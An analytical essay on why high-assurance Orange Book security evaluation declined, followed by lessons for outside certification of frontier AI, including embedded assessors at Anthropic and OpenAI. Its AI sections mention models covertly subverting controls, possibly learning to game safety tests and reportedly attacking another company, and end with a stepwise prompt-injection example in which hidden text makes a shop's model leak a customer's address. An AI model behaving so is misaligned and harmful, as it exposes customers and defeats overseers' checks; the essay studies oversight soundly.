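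Schell's own company, Gemini Computers, made the same calculation. When he joined it full time after leaving the Air Force in 1984, it aimed for B3 because it lacked the staff for formal methods and saw no market for A1. Then the main contractor on Blacker, the NSA's network encryption project, needed an A1 operating system for one component and approached Gemini, which later met the A1 requirements. The episode supports Schell's claim that vendors would build such systems if customers ordered them, but it also shows that even a committed believer would not build for A1 without an order.

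### The NSA and the National Bureau of Standards

Many people in the armed services did not want the NSA to be the body that rated commercial products. Schell, who attended early meetings about a computer security centre, recalls that the one thing everybody agreed on was that it could go "anywhere except NSA". The NSA kept its own secrets on closed systems, so it had no urgent need for multilevel security. The services feared that the NSA would set a standard nobody could meet.

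Walker worried about the NSA's methods because its communications security staff told contractors exactly what to build and kept the work secret. He wanted an open organisation that would persuade companies to improve their ordinary products. In early 1980 he proposed a federal centre at the National Bureau of Standards, the part of the Commerce Department that advised civilian agencies on buying computers.

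In August Walker explained the plan to the NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman. Walker remembered Inman pounding the desk and threatening to go to the president to stop it, then calmly offering to accept a centre inside the NSA. Inman had already agreed this in private with Walker's boss. Walker won one concession, that the centre would be separate from the communications security organisation.

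When Schell arrived as deputy director in 1981, the centre was a list of 35 people scattered around Washington, and its director had another full-time job. He and the director found offices and brought the staff together. The compromise gave the centre a powerful parent agency, but it also meant that the people evaluating commercial products worked inside an agency that developed its own secure systems.

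### The loss of autonomy

In 1985 the NSA merged its computer security and communications security functions, which had been separate, and in 1990 it moved the NCSC's research and evaluation work into its communications security organisation.

Schell told Yost that the merger drove away the best staff, and that David Bell, Marvin Schaefer and the other leading specialists had all left within two years. He said that vendors had tried to hire his young engineers when he worked there, but that a few years after the merger he would have wanted almost none of the staff for his own company.

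Some of them might have left anyway. Schell had tried and failed to get the NSA to create a career path for computer security specialists, so few could expect to reach senior posts. Schell may also remember the early years too fondly, since vendors had complained to Schaefer that evaluators knew less than the developers whose work they judged. The reorganisations did not stop high-assurance evaluation, because the NCSC issued 12 of its 15 high-assurance ratings after 1990. Any harm they did probably came from making companies less willing to start new projects.

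### What "C2 by '92" required

The slogan "C2 by '92" came from the *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection*, which the National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee (NTISSC) issued on 15 July 1987. The policy gave federal agencies and their contractors five years to provide at least C2 protection on any multi-user computer where some users were not authorised to see all the classified or sensitive information it held. Lipner's reference list dates the policy to 1978, evidently a misprint, since the Orange Book did not exist then.

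C2 was a minimum, and an agency might have to add protection if a risk assessment showed the need. But NTISSC did not specify when an agency had to use B2, B3 or A1. Agencies could make exceptions when better security would cost too much, be technically unsound or delay their operations, provided an official recorded the reasons in writing. The policy required C2 features but not a product with a C2 rating. The National Computer Security Center published guides to help agencies certify and approve systems that had to meet the policy.

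These terms explain the critics' objection. The policy covered machines that held Top Secret data and had users cleared only to Secret. C2 met the minimum for such a machine unless someone's risk assessment led to a higher requirement, even though C2 has no labels and was never meant to keep those users from that data. In Schell's view, the C classes protected against amateurs such as a bored college student, and only A1 dealt with a determined enemy who might tamper with the system itself.

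He had therefore proposed that the government pay for A1 evaluations, perhaps share the cost of B3 and charge vendors for everything below. But nobody found a workable way for the government to bill a company such as IBM for an evaluation, so the NCSC evaluated C2 products for free as well.

Lipner describes the policy as a way to create demand for C2 products and fill the Evaluated Products List. He suggests that the NCSC turned to C2 because it had so few high-assurance products, or so few products of any kind. His yearly figures make it possible to check what followed:

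| Ratings completed | C2 | B1 | B2, B3 and A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1987 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 1988–1992 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| 1993–1998 | 18 | 19 | 9 |

The policy probably explains only part of the growth in the lower classes. Lipner thinks it worked, because agencies eventually found it hard to buy a commercial operating system that had not been through a C2 evaluation. But the NCSC completed no more C2 evaluations in the five years before the deadline than in the four years up to 1987, and the increase came after the deadline. Slow preparation and evaluation could account for the delay, but B1 ratings grew just as strongly even though the policy did not require B1.

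The figures are also evidence against the claim that the policy destroyed a healthy supply of high-assurance systems. Only SCOMP and Multics had high-assurance ratings when NTISSC issued the policy, and Digital Equipment kept working on its VAX security kernel for more than two years afterwards. The policy may still have discouraged new projects. A vendor deciding what to build in 1988 could see that C2 would meet the federal minimum, but had no similar guarantee that anyone would have to buy B2 or above.

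### Export controls

Export rules hurt the highest classes more directly. The State Department tightly controlled foreign sales of B3 and A1 operating systems because the government did not want other countries to study them in detail and feared that adversaries who used them would be harder to spy on. Vendors therefore had the smallest market for the systems that cost the most to develop. Digital's developers expected the controls to interfere with sales even to close NATO allies.

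Export controls also covered the verification tools that the NCSC endorsed for A1 work. In Walker's view, the limits on who could see or use the tools, along with the forced conversions to Multics, contributed to the technology's demise.

Vendors of lower-class products faced a milder problem abroad. The NCSC evaluated only American products, so other countries set up rival schemes. A company that wanted to sell in both the United States and Europe therefore needed two evaluations.

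Export controls fit the pattern of ratings better than most of the other policies, because they restricted products in the top classes much more than those at C2 and B1. But they cannot explain the shortage at B2, because the strictest rules began at B3. B2 products earned only six ratings in 15 years, barely more than B3 products did.

### Waiting for the NSA

Schell also accuses the NSA of undercutting the companies whose products it rated. He says Gemini had 30 promising customers, all of whom decided to wait for MISSI, an NSA programme that was supposed to provide multilevel security. They were sure the NSA would approve its own system, but Gemini could not guarantee approval for theirs. According to Schell, the NSA never delivered the system, and its later projects also led buyers to wait.

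Schell cites a 2005 retrospective by David Bell, which reported a similar complaint from the head of Boeing's A1 project that the NSA had put the A1 vendors out of business. Schell calls this plausible but says he cannot speak personally to the NSA's motives. He and the Boeing project head both represented companies that had lost sales, and the customers' explanations are not on record. Still, policy could reduce demand in this way, because an agency that expects a free or pre-approved government system next year has a good reason not to buy a commercial one now.

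The NSA also lost interest in A1 systems it had funded. LOCK's software was hard to port to newer hardware, and Smith recalls that the agency did not want to repeat the work with more portable software. He says the NSA instead produced SELinux, a version of Linux with mandatory access controls, and "flushed formal assurance down the toilet". Lipner thinks Red Hat's version of SELinux might have been a candidate for B1.

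Defence cuts after the Cold War strengthened the preference for ordinary commercial products. Schell suspects that people no longer saw a threat, and that this also explains why the NCSC lost its independence, though he calls the idea speculative. The dates do not fit well, because the first merger came in 1985 and vendors were no longer starting high-assurance projects by about 1990, before the Soviet Union collapsed. The cuts made a revival less likely, but they came too late to have begun the decline.

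### Whether government could have made the market

Against the policy account, Lipner argues that the government was never a big enough customer to change how vendors built their products. Commercial buyers mattered more, and by 1990 they had shown they did not want mandatory controls. In his view, government customers did not value the required changes either.

Schell thinks there was more commercial interest than this suggests. General Motors used the labels in Multics to protect its engineering data. In the late 1990s he advised the Black Forest Group, a consortium of very large companies, whose members told him that malicious software was their worst unsolved problem. They wanted a secure platform for the organisations that issue digital certificates, which computers use to check each other's identity. A large bank and a certificate vendor built a prototype without the high-assurance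 component. A competitor then bought the vendor and cancelled the arrangement, and the group gave up. These companies cared about the threat, but their interest did not lead to many orders for A1 products.

The disagreement is partly about what the government was trying to achieve. Steady funding and firm requirements could probably have produced more systems like SACDIN, each designed for an agency willing to pay for it. Walker's strategy was harder because it depended on persuading companies to put high assurance into products they would sell to everyone. The government had given up much of its control over what vendors built, but it did not commit to buying the products.

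## Testing the explanations against each other

Each of the five explanations has supporting cases, but most of those cases fit several explanations. Digital Equipment's secure operating system for its VAX minicomputers is the clearest example. Its history includes slow development, weak demand, ageing hardware, export limits and a model of security that few businesses wanted.

### The VAX security kernel

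Digital conceived the project in 1981, and a 1982 feasibility study was favourable. The kernel was a virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several separate ones. Customers could get better security and keep their existing operating systems and applications, which could run inside the virtual machines without extensive changes.

A research prototype was running by 1984, but full testing outside the company did not begin until late 1989. By then the kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, several times as many as SCOMP's. The field test went very well, and the developers were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating. But they never finished its formal specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines. Lipner, the manager responsible, admitted in 1993 that the proof work had never been as closely tied to the programming as he wanted.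 The A1 rating was therefore still a prediction when he cancelled the project in 1990.

The product also had commercial weaknesses. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting computers within a building, and potential users complained. The VAX models it ran on were slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest machines. It was also a time-sharing system, and many customers had moved to workstations. Digital had plans to fix these problems, but Lipner said the company was never convinced that the market would repay the extra development. He decided that cancelling the kernel was better business than selling it at a loss.

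In a 1991 retrospective, Paul Karger and four colleagues reported that some of the developers disagreed and thought there were enough potential users. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the developers had met people who wanted the system, while Lipner needed customers who would pay for a network connection, a move to new hardware and the rest of the evaluation. Karger and his colleagues also expected export controls to interfere with many sales, which supports Lipner's pessimism.

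Mary Ellen Zurko, who co-wrote the 1991 paper, later wrote about the project with Lipner. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) is mainly about technical lessons, but Lipner cites it to support his statement that the market was too small, so Zurko may have come to accept his view.

Smith, who analysed LOCK's costs, writes that the kernel reached a commercial model of the VAX. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the manager who cancelled the kernel says Digital chose not to ship it. Digital did change the VAX architecture to support virtual machines, and Smith may have had those changes in mind.

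Lipner did not give slow evaluation as a reason for the cancellation. Eight years passed before full field testing began, and by then the hardware was already old, so the time it took to build the kernel caused much of the project's trouble. In his account, addressing the old hardware, the missing Ethernet support and the shift to workstations would have cost money that future sales had to cover. Enough orders would have given Digital a reason to spend it.

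### What each explanation predicts

The VAX kernel is one case, and the main account of its cancellation comes from the person who cancelled it. We can test the explanations better by working out what each implies about the other products.

| Explanation | When new projects should stop | Classes that should suffer | What should happen once the cause is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow evaluation | As delays become known, in the mid-1980s | All of them, the upper ones most | Faster evaluation brings vendors back |
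| High cost, few buyers | After the first poor sales | Those that require a redesign, from B2 up | Firm orders produce systems |
| Personal computers and networks | As time-sharing declines, in the late 1980s | All those designed for shared machines | Vendors build secure workstations and servers |
| Mismatched threats | As soon as vendors look beyond defence | Those with labels, from B1 up | High assurance without labels finds new buyers |
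| Policy neglect | After budget cuts or changes of priority | Those that no policy requires, from B1 up | Steady sponsorship produces systems |

The dates do little to separate the five explanations. Between 1985 and 1990, the NSA merged its security organisations, the government set C2 as its minimum, workstations spread, and vendors learned how few copies a system like SCOMP could sell. All five are consistent with a halt in new projects around 1990. The differences between evaluation classes are more informative.

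### The step from B1 to B2

Comparing the lower classes comes close to a controlled experiment. B1 added labels to C2 but required so little extra evidence that Schell has said it could just as well have been called C3. The expensive redesign began at B2.

The number of ratings fell from 32 at C2 to 28 at B1, then to 6 at B2. If labels had put vendors off, the sharp drop should have come between C2 and B1. Repeat evaluations inflate the B1 and B2 figures, and the ratings don't measure how many customers used the labels. But they do show that vendors were willing to add mandatory controls when they could do so without rebuilding the system.

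The lack of a federal requirement can't by itself explain the drop at B2, because "C2 by '92" didn't require B1 either, and B1 still grew. But some vendors might have done the extra work for B2 if it had been required.

Slow evaluation doesn't explain the drop well either. C2 and B1 vendors also had to wait, and the NCSC later handled many more products. By Lipner's count, it completed no more than four evaluations in any year up to 1991, but 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995. These figures don't show how long each product waited. Still, if a shortage of evaluators had been holding back high-assurance projects, new ones should have started in the mid-1990s, and Lipner found none.

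Some developers carried labels and multilevel security over to workstations. *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (Neumann, 2024) includes recollections from several veterans of the field. One of them, Van Vleck, mentions a "compartmented-mode workstation" from Sun and a multilevel version of Unix from Bell Labs, which could show windows at different security levels. It was harder to repeat the high-assurance work on each new platform and find enough buyers to pay for it.

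### Commercial laboratories and the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, the international scheme signed in 1999, removed several suspected causes of the decline at once. Commercial laboratories did most of the evaluation work, while government staff advised them and checked the results. A vendor no longer needed separate evaluations for the United States and Europe. The scheme also largely separated security features from the evidence for them, so a simple product without secrecy labels could seek a high assurance rating.

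Evaluation capacity increased after the first four American laboratories received approval in 2000. Within a few years, eight laboratories had evaluated about 50 products between them, while the NCSC had completed 76 evaluations in 15 years. This comparison overstates the increase, because the laboratories evaluated firewalls and biometric devices as well as operating systems. It is less clear whether individual evaluations became faster. Lipner gives no durations, but he writes that the early Common Criteria evaluations resembled the old ones and still required extensive design documents and frequent interpretations.

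High-assurance general-purpose systems did not return. As of 2014, Lipner counted only one surviving product from the Orange Book's upper classes, SCOMP's successor STOP. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of government evaluators, or the compulsory labels, had been holding back a large market. The evidence would be stronger if the new rating scheme had come in 1990, because by 1999 vendors had gone about ten years without starting a high-assurance project, and the scheme could not bring back teams that had broken up.

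From about 2005, some countries in the scheme began to question whether even ordinary evaluations did much good. They eventually decided that detailed examinations based on design documents brought no benefit, and chose instead to specify a product's security features narrowly, along with the tests for them.

In early 2014 the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which ran the American scheme, applied this view to operating systems, the Orange Book's original subject. According to Lipner, NIAP stated that evaluating them broadly did not provide enough security to justify the cost. Future evaluations would test only specific features.

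NIAP continued to certify operating systems. It significantly revised its requirements in 2015, and its *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022) updated them to work with NIAP's separate requirements for Bluetooth and other functions. Oracle announced that Oracle Linux 7 had passed an evaluation against an earlier version of these requirements and had also reached Evaluation Assurance Level 1, the lowest of the Common Criteria's seven levels.

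The 2014 statement mainly reflects experience with ordinary commercial systems, whose vendors had written documents to satisfy evaluators but had rarely changed the design. It is good evidence that a long examination of an ordinary product isn't worth the money, but it doesn't show how much security customers would have gained from a B3 or A1 design.

### Two trials with a willing sponsor

MISSI, the NSA programme that Gemini's potential customers were waiting for, offers a partial test of the policy explanation. It tried to add high-assurance protection to commercial products, and its best-known part was an encryption card called Fortezza. MISSI had the official backing that vendors lacked, but according to *NetTop 8 Years Later*, a retrospective on a later NSA project, it still lost out on desktop computers because of its cost, inconvenience and poor interoperability.

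MISSI's failure suggests that those customers wanted more than the NSA's approval. This is only a partial test because MISSI worked alongside ordinary operating systems rather than replacing them. *NetTop 8 Years Later* also agrees with Lipner that the government market was far too small to influence successful vendors.

The need for high-assurance products had not gone away. At the end of the 1990s, the NSA shifted its emphasis to perimeter defence, intrusion monitoring and risk management. Its advisory board then warned about how far commercial products had come to dominate the government's most sensitive systems. Agencies could have a serious security problem and still not buy the products meant to solve it.

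A commercial trial had a similar result. In about 1999, Steven Bellovin, a network security specialist then at AT&T, tried to build a multilevel system to protect very sensitive company data. In his statement for Neumann, he recalls that it needed trusted programs "all over the place" to move data between levels. He gave up because too many people would have had to write those programs and he had no assurance that they would be correct.

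Bellovin uses an online shop to explain the difficulty:

1. A customer connects over the Internet. The customer has no clearance, so the connection and the web server both have to run at Unclassified.
2. The server has to look up the customer's card number. Under the rule against reading up, the number must also be Unclassified, which does nothing to keep customers' data apart.
3. The shop could give each customer a separate category. A trusted program would then have to identify the customer and start a copy of the server in the right category.
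4. To take payment, the server has to send the card number to a billing computer, which needs access to every customer's category. The shop therefore needs another trusted program.

By this point the shop's security depends mostly on the exceptions, where the Bell–LaPadula rules help little. Bellovin's example supports the mismatch explanation for businesses, including those with serious security problems and expert staff. It also counts against the hope that networks would eventually create a commercial market for multilevel systems.

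Bellovin has another objection, which applies even without labels. After the Internet Worm, a self-copying program, spread in 1988, he reread the Orange Book and concluded that nothing in it would have stopped the attack. A more senior colleague replied that B3 would have, because it required a thorough search for bugs. Bellovin did not believe any search could be that thorough. He adds that most recent security problems have been in applications, outside the kernel. Schell and Karger's argument was stronger for deliberate tampering with the operating system than for flaws of this kind.

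### STOP and GEMSOS

STOP, the successor to SCOMP, was on sale from BAE Systems in 2014. It is less certain that GEMSOS, the kernel that Schell's company Gemini developed, survived. Neumann writes that Schell had more recently been trying to revive it, which suggests it was no longer in regular production.

SCOMP and Gemini both had help that the VAX kernel lacked. SCOMP had government funding. Gemini had Blacker as a customer, and its engineers could draw on Schell's published work from the Naval Postgraduate School. Digital designed its kernel as a product for many customers and had to justify every further expense by expected sales.

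SCOMP and GEMSOS also did specialised work on networks, where a customer could install one secure machine without replacing everyone's computer. The VAX kernel had to compete with other general-purpose systems, including Digital's own newer machines.

The SCOMP product line survived, but Honeywell aimed only for B3 with the next version, giving up the design proof that had distinguished A1. This suggests that the remaining customers stayed because of the architecture, or because they had no alternative, more than because of the proof.

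Such advantages did not guarantee success. LOCK had government money and Boeing's secure network product had a specialised job, but neither sold widely.

### What the witnesses had at stake

Most of the evidence about why companies gave up comes from people recalling their own projects, often decades later. *Oral history interview with Steven B. Lipner* (2012) covers a career that included the Anderson panel, early modelling work at MITRE and the VAX project. Lipner later led the creation of Microsoft's rules for developing secure software. He has an obvious reason to believe that cancelling the VAX kernel was right, and his work at Microsoft gives him a reason to prefer secure development practices to outside evaluation.

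But he also writes, in Neumann's collection, that he doesn't think anyone has ever used his own 1982 paper, though as far as he knows it is still required reading for a professional security exam. The paper recommended mandatory controls to businesses.

Lipner's emphasis has changed. In 1993 he stressed poor sales prospects, old hardware and the move to workstations. In 2024 he gave more weight to how awkward multilevel systems were to use, and to cheaper personal computers and networks. The two explanations are compatible, but the earlier one is probably the better guide to his reasons in 1990, because the later one draws on another three decades in which multilevel security failed to spread.

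Schell and Schaefer helped run the NCSC, and both tend to put most of the blame on others, Schell on the NSA and Schaefer on the evaluators. Neumann was a principal designer of early secure systems and hopes to revive multilevel security on a new kind of hardware, so he has reason to treat the past failures as avoidable.

Most of these people agree that vendors could not find enough customers, including some who had good reason to wish otherwise. Even Schell's company had seen no market for A1 before Blacker. Karger and his colleagues are the main exception, but they did not have to set a price or make a profit. The shortage of buyers is therefore better supported than any single witness's explanation of who was to blame for it.

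### What was enough to stop a project

A shortage of paying customers seems to be enough to stop a high-assurance project, and no other proposed cause has evidence this strong. It stopped the VAX kernel after a successful field test and led Honeywell to give up formal work on SCOMP. When a customer insisted on high assurance, as with SACDIN and Blacker, vendors built the system despite the other obstacles.

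A vendor with enough sales could have absorbed the cost of assurance, so cost alone does not explain the decline. Cost mattered most at the step from B1 to B2, where vendors had to redesign their systems without knowing whether anyone would buy the result. Low sales then kept prices high, which is the vicious circle described earlier.

The mismatched threat model and government policy help explain why there were so few buyers. Businesses had little use for secrecy labels, so vendors could not count on a market large enough to pay for a redesign. That left the government, which wanted high assurance but often waived its own requirements. The mismatch probably did more harm than the policy failures, because commercial customers bought far more computers. This ranking relies heavily on Lipner, though, and Schell would dispute it.

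Slow evaluation and the shift to personal computers and networks contributed to the decline. Delays cost money and left products outdated, especially in the upper classes, but C2 and B1 grew despite them. The shift to new platforms ruined the prospects of systems designed for time-sharing, but it does not explain why vendors kept adding labels to newer systems without rebuilding them to B2. Export controls shrank an already small market, but only at B3 and A1.

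Some of the supposed causes were at least partly effects. The NCSC seems to have turned to C2 partly because so few products had reached the higher classes, which then gave vendors less reason to aim for those classes. The hardware was often ageing because development was slow. Evaluation may have been slow partly because evaluators completed only four A1 ratings in 15 years and so had few chances to learn to work faster.

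The policy explanation has never been fully tested. The government paid for individual secure systems and required C2 features on a large class of machines, but it never enforced a requirement for B2 or above across a comparable range of purchases for long enough to let a vendor recover the cost of a redesign. SACDIN and Blacker show that firm orders could produce specialised systems. Schell and Lipner still disagree about whether such orders could also have changed the operating systems that companies sold to everyone.

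## Which causes threaten certification of AI by outside evaluators

In June 2025 Microsoft published eight case studies of how other industries test risky technology, to draw lessons for AI. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, wrote the one on computer security. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, he starts with time-sharing, which made military customers wonder how to keep secrets from other users. Many experts thought the answer was to set security standards and test systems against them. Baker still considers this the closest thing to an answer, but calls it "at best a partial success". He sees its failures as partly a story about the politics of the time, and expects that story to reveal a lot about how AI standards will succeed and fail.

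The Orange Book's record supports calling it a "partial success", since vendors earned many C2 and B1 ratings but few higher ones. Politics doesn't fully explain the decline of high-assurance evaluation. Digital Equipment cancelled its VAX security kernel for lack of customers, and businesses would have had little use for secrecy labels under any government. Lipner also calls the history a cautionary tale, but his warning is for people who want to mandate better security.

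Another of Baker's points fits the evidence better. According to Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which summarises the case studies, he said that early design choices carry the "DNA" of their historical moment. The experts agreed that such choices are hard to undo. The Orange Book was written for time-sharing machines that held military secrets, and those who inherited it spent 15 years interpreting the text.

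In the other case studies, aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants go through strict testing before use, which gives strong assurance but is expensive and slow to adapt. These regimes often followed well-documented disasters and draw on decades of technical standards. Microsoft contrasts them with cybersecurity, where the tested system depends heavily on changing surroundings. As an AI developer, Microsoft has an interest in flexible rules, but the contrast is fair.

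### Three kinds of assessment

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a "conformity assessment" of high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. These systems include software that screens job applicants and AI that controls a safety function in a medical device. The assessment checks requirements such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. Developers often do it themselves, as with hiring software, but makers of medical devices generally need an independent body approved by a government. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules that do not require a certificate.

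A proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, is closer to the Orange Book. It covers "frontier" systems, meaning those no more than a year behind the most advanced, and has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors spend weeks on a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them.
- At AAL-2, they spend months, see more confidential information and examine risks across the company.
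- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Unlike the Orange Book's classes, these levels measure only the strength of the evidence. A developer would not have to add unwanted features to earn a higher level, so the proposal avoids the problem banks had with secrecy labels.

The third kind puts outside assessors inside the developer. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

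OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the programme fell well short of this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the programme's terms, and two of the assessors have published their own terms.

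| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | A main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers (six people, four months) | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour (six weeks from early December) | May not publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
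| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | Works within access agreed with OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

These assessors publish reports, as the NCSC did, but without a rating that a buyer could put in a contract.

### What a year's delay would mean

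METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, which are largely software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, time horizons will grow about tenfold each year.

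During a one-year evaluation, the length of tasks that AI models can handle would double 3.3 times, a roughly tenfold rise. METR estimated that the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. An evaluator who spent a year evaluating one of those models would publish when the newest models could handle tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

A recent review shows the effect on a smaller scale. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, 113 days (about one doubling period) after 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

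| Evaluation | Length | Rise in time horizon at the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | 6 weeks | 1.3 times |
| METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models | 113 days | 2 times |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | 4 months | 2.2 times |
| C2 or B1, by the NCSC's estimate | 1 year | 10 times |
| Multics at B2 | 33 months | about 570 times |

The last row extrapolates a trend that nobody can count on lasting that long, so it is not a forecast. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. If it were six months, the time horizon would quadruple in a year. The time horizon measures ability at certain tasks, not danger, so a tenfold rise does not make a model ten times as risky.

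Delay could still do more harm to AI certificates than it did to the Orange Book. The case for an AI model's safety may depend on what the model cannot yet do, such as carry out a long cyberattack unaided, and that is little evidence about a more capable successor. Multics, by contrast, did not become less secure when a rival brought out a faster machine. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop holding. The AI Act is less strict about time, allowing a certificate from an outside body to last four or five years, although a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

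### What continuous access gives up

Assessors who keep working with a developer can avoid some of this delay. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the same day as its verdict on the July models, and the assessment covered a month that had ended five days earlier. The NCSC's Ratings Maintenance Program was also meant to keep ratings current, but it relied on analysts employed by the vendor and covered ratings only up to B1.

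Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and describe the important ones in general terms. The terms were worse for the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which Anthropic could have vetoed entirely, although it made no redactions. An outsider still cannot check how well the October evidence supports METR's conclusions, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

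OpenAI also controls much of what its assessors see. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on requests for further access. Transluce accepts no payment and may report which requests OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

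Goodfire is the least clearly independent evaluator. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should neither depend on the company they assess nor own shares in it. NCSC staff had conflicts of interest too, since the NSA also developed secure systems, but vendors could not choose which staff examined their products.

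Embedded assessors also lack fixed criteria. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Developers report results on tests of model behaviour, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

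Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial answer by having evaluators test specific claims by the developer. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI tests four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting controls and that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Evidence could contradict each claim. But the claims concern only OpenAI, so a favourable report would not show a buyer how the company compares with its rivals. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also published its own list of areas and principles for assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication.

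Schell insisted on a single scale for the Orange Book because procurement officers could not compare security designs. Procurement officers today would have similar trouble comparing five reports that differ in what they evaluate, how much access the evaluators had, and what was redacted.

### Who would insist on a certificate

Weak demand is the best-supported cause of the Orange Book's failure. A voluntary AI certificate would face the same problem if buyers were willing to choose uncertified models.

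In the United States, most of the pressure for outside assessment does not come from buyers. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. A 2026 presidential order asks developers to give the government access to new frontier models at least 30 days before release, and provides for third parties to preview them for risks to critical infrastructure. *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*, a report on the order, describes these measures as voluntary. Neither the pledge nor the order requires customers to refuse a model that has not been assessed.

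Procurement could threaten certification of AI by outside evaluators if agencies don't enforce their own purchasing requirements. A commentary listed in Lawfare's *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech* argues that federal purchasing can impose the licensing requirement that the order disclaims. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that governments write audits into purchasing rules, above all for defence and health. Under the Orange Book, however, agencies repeatedly asked for secure products and then waived the requirement.

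Military buyers may also want something different from what safety assessors provide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* focuses on whether models the Pentagon acquires will perform their missions, including under attack or with unfamiliar data. A commander could be satisfied that a model will perform without learning whether its developer can control its most advanced internal models. The Orange Book had the reverse problem, since its proofs covered information leaks but not whether the system would keep running.

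Insurers might demand evaluation more consistently than government officials did. An official who waived a B2 requirement did not bear the losses from any later break-in, but an insurer that covers losses from AI has money at stake and could charge an unaudited developer more. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require the frontier AI companies they buy from to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. They also want governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude such risks from their policies. If insurers may exclude AI risks and nobody requires developers to have the cover, insurers have no reason to ask for an audit.

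The law can also reward good practice without requiring a certificate. Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software UnStandards*, discusses an Ohio law that gives businesses legal protection after a data breach if they had adopted suitable controls, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. This gives businesses a reason to follow a framework, but not necessarily to have a demanding outsider check their work. RAND researchers studied seven American security schemes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Federal agencies or industry consortia oversee these schemes, which aim to raise security by enforcing common standards. Frontier AI still largely lacks both the standards and the enforcement.

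A legal minimum might lead developers to seek only that minimum. The "C2 by '92" policy helped increase the number of evaluated C2 products but gave vendors no reason to aim for B2. If a government required AAL-1 for the AI systems it buys, developers could stop there, just as vendors stopped at C2, which needed no redesign. AAL-2 would require developers to give outsiders more access to the company, so governments would probably have to require it separately.

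### A tested model in an untested system

Developers increasingly sell models as agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. A test of the model alone can miss risks that come from the connection. Suppose the following happens:

1. An assessor tests a model in a chat window and finds that it reliably refuses requests for private data.
2. A shop connects the model to its e-mail and customer database so that it can answer complaints.
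3. A criminal sends a complaint with hidden text that instructs the model to look up another customer's address and include it in the reply.
4. The model takes the hidden text for a legitimate instruction and sends the address.

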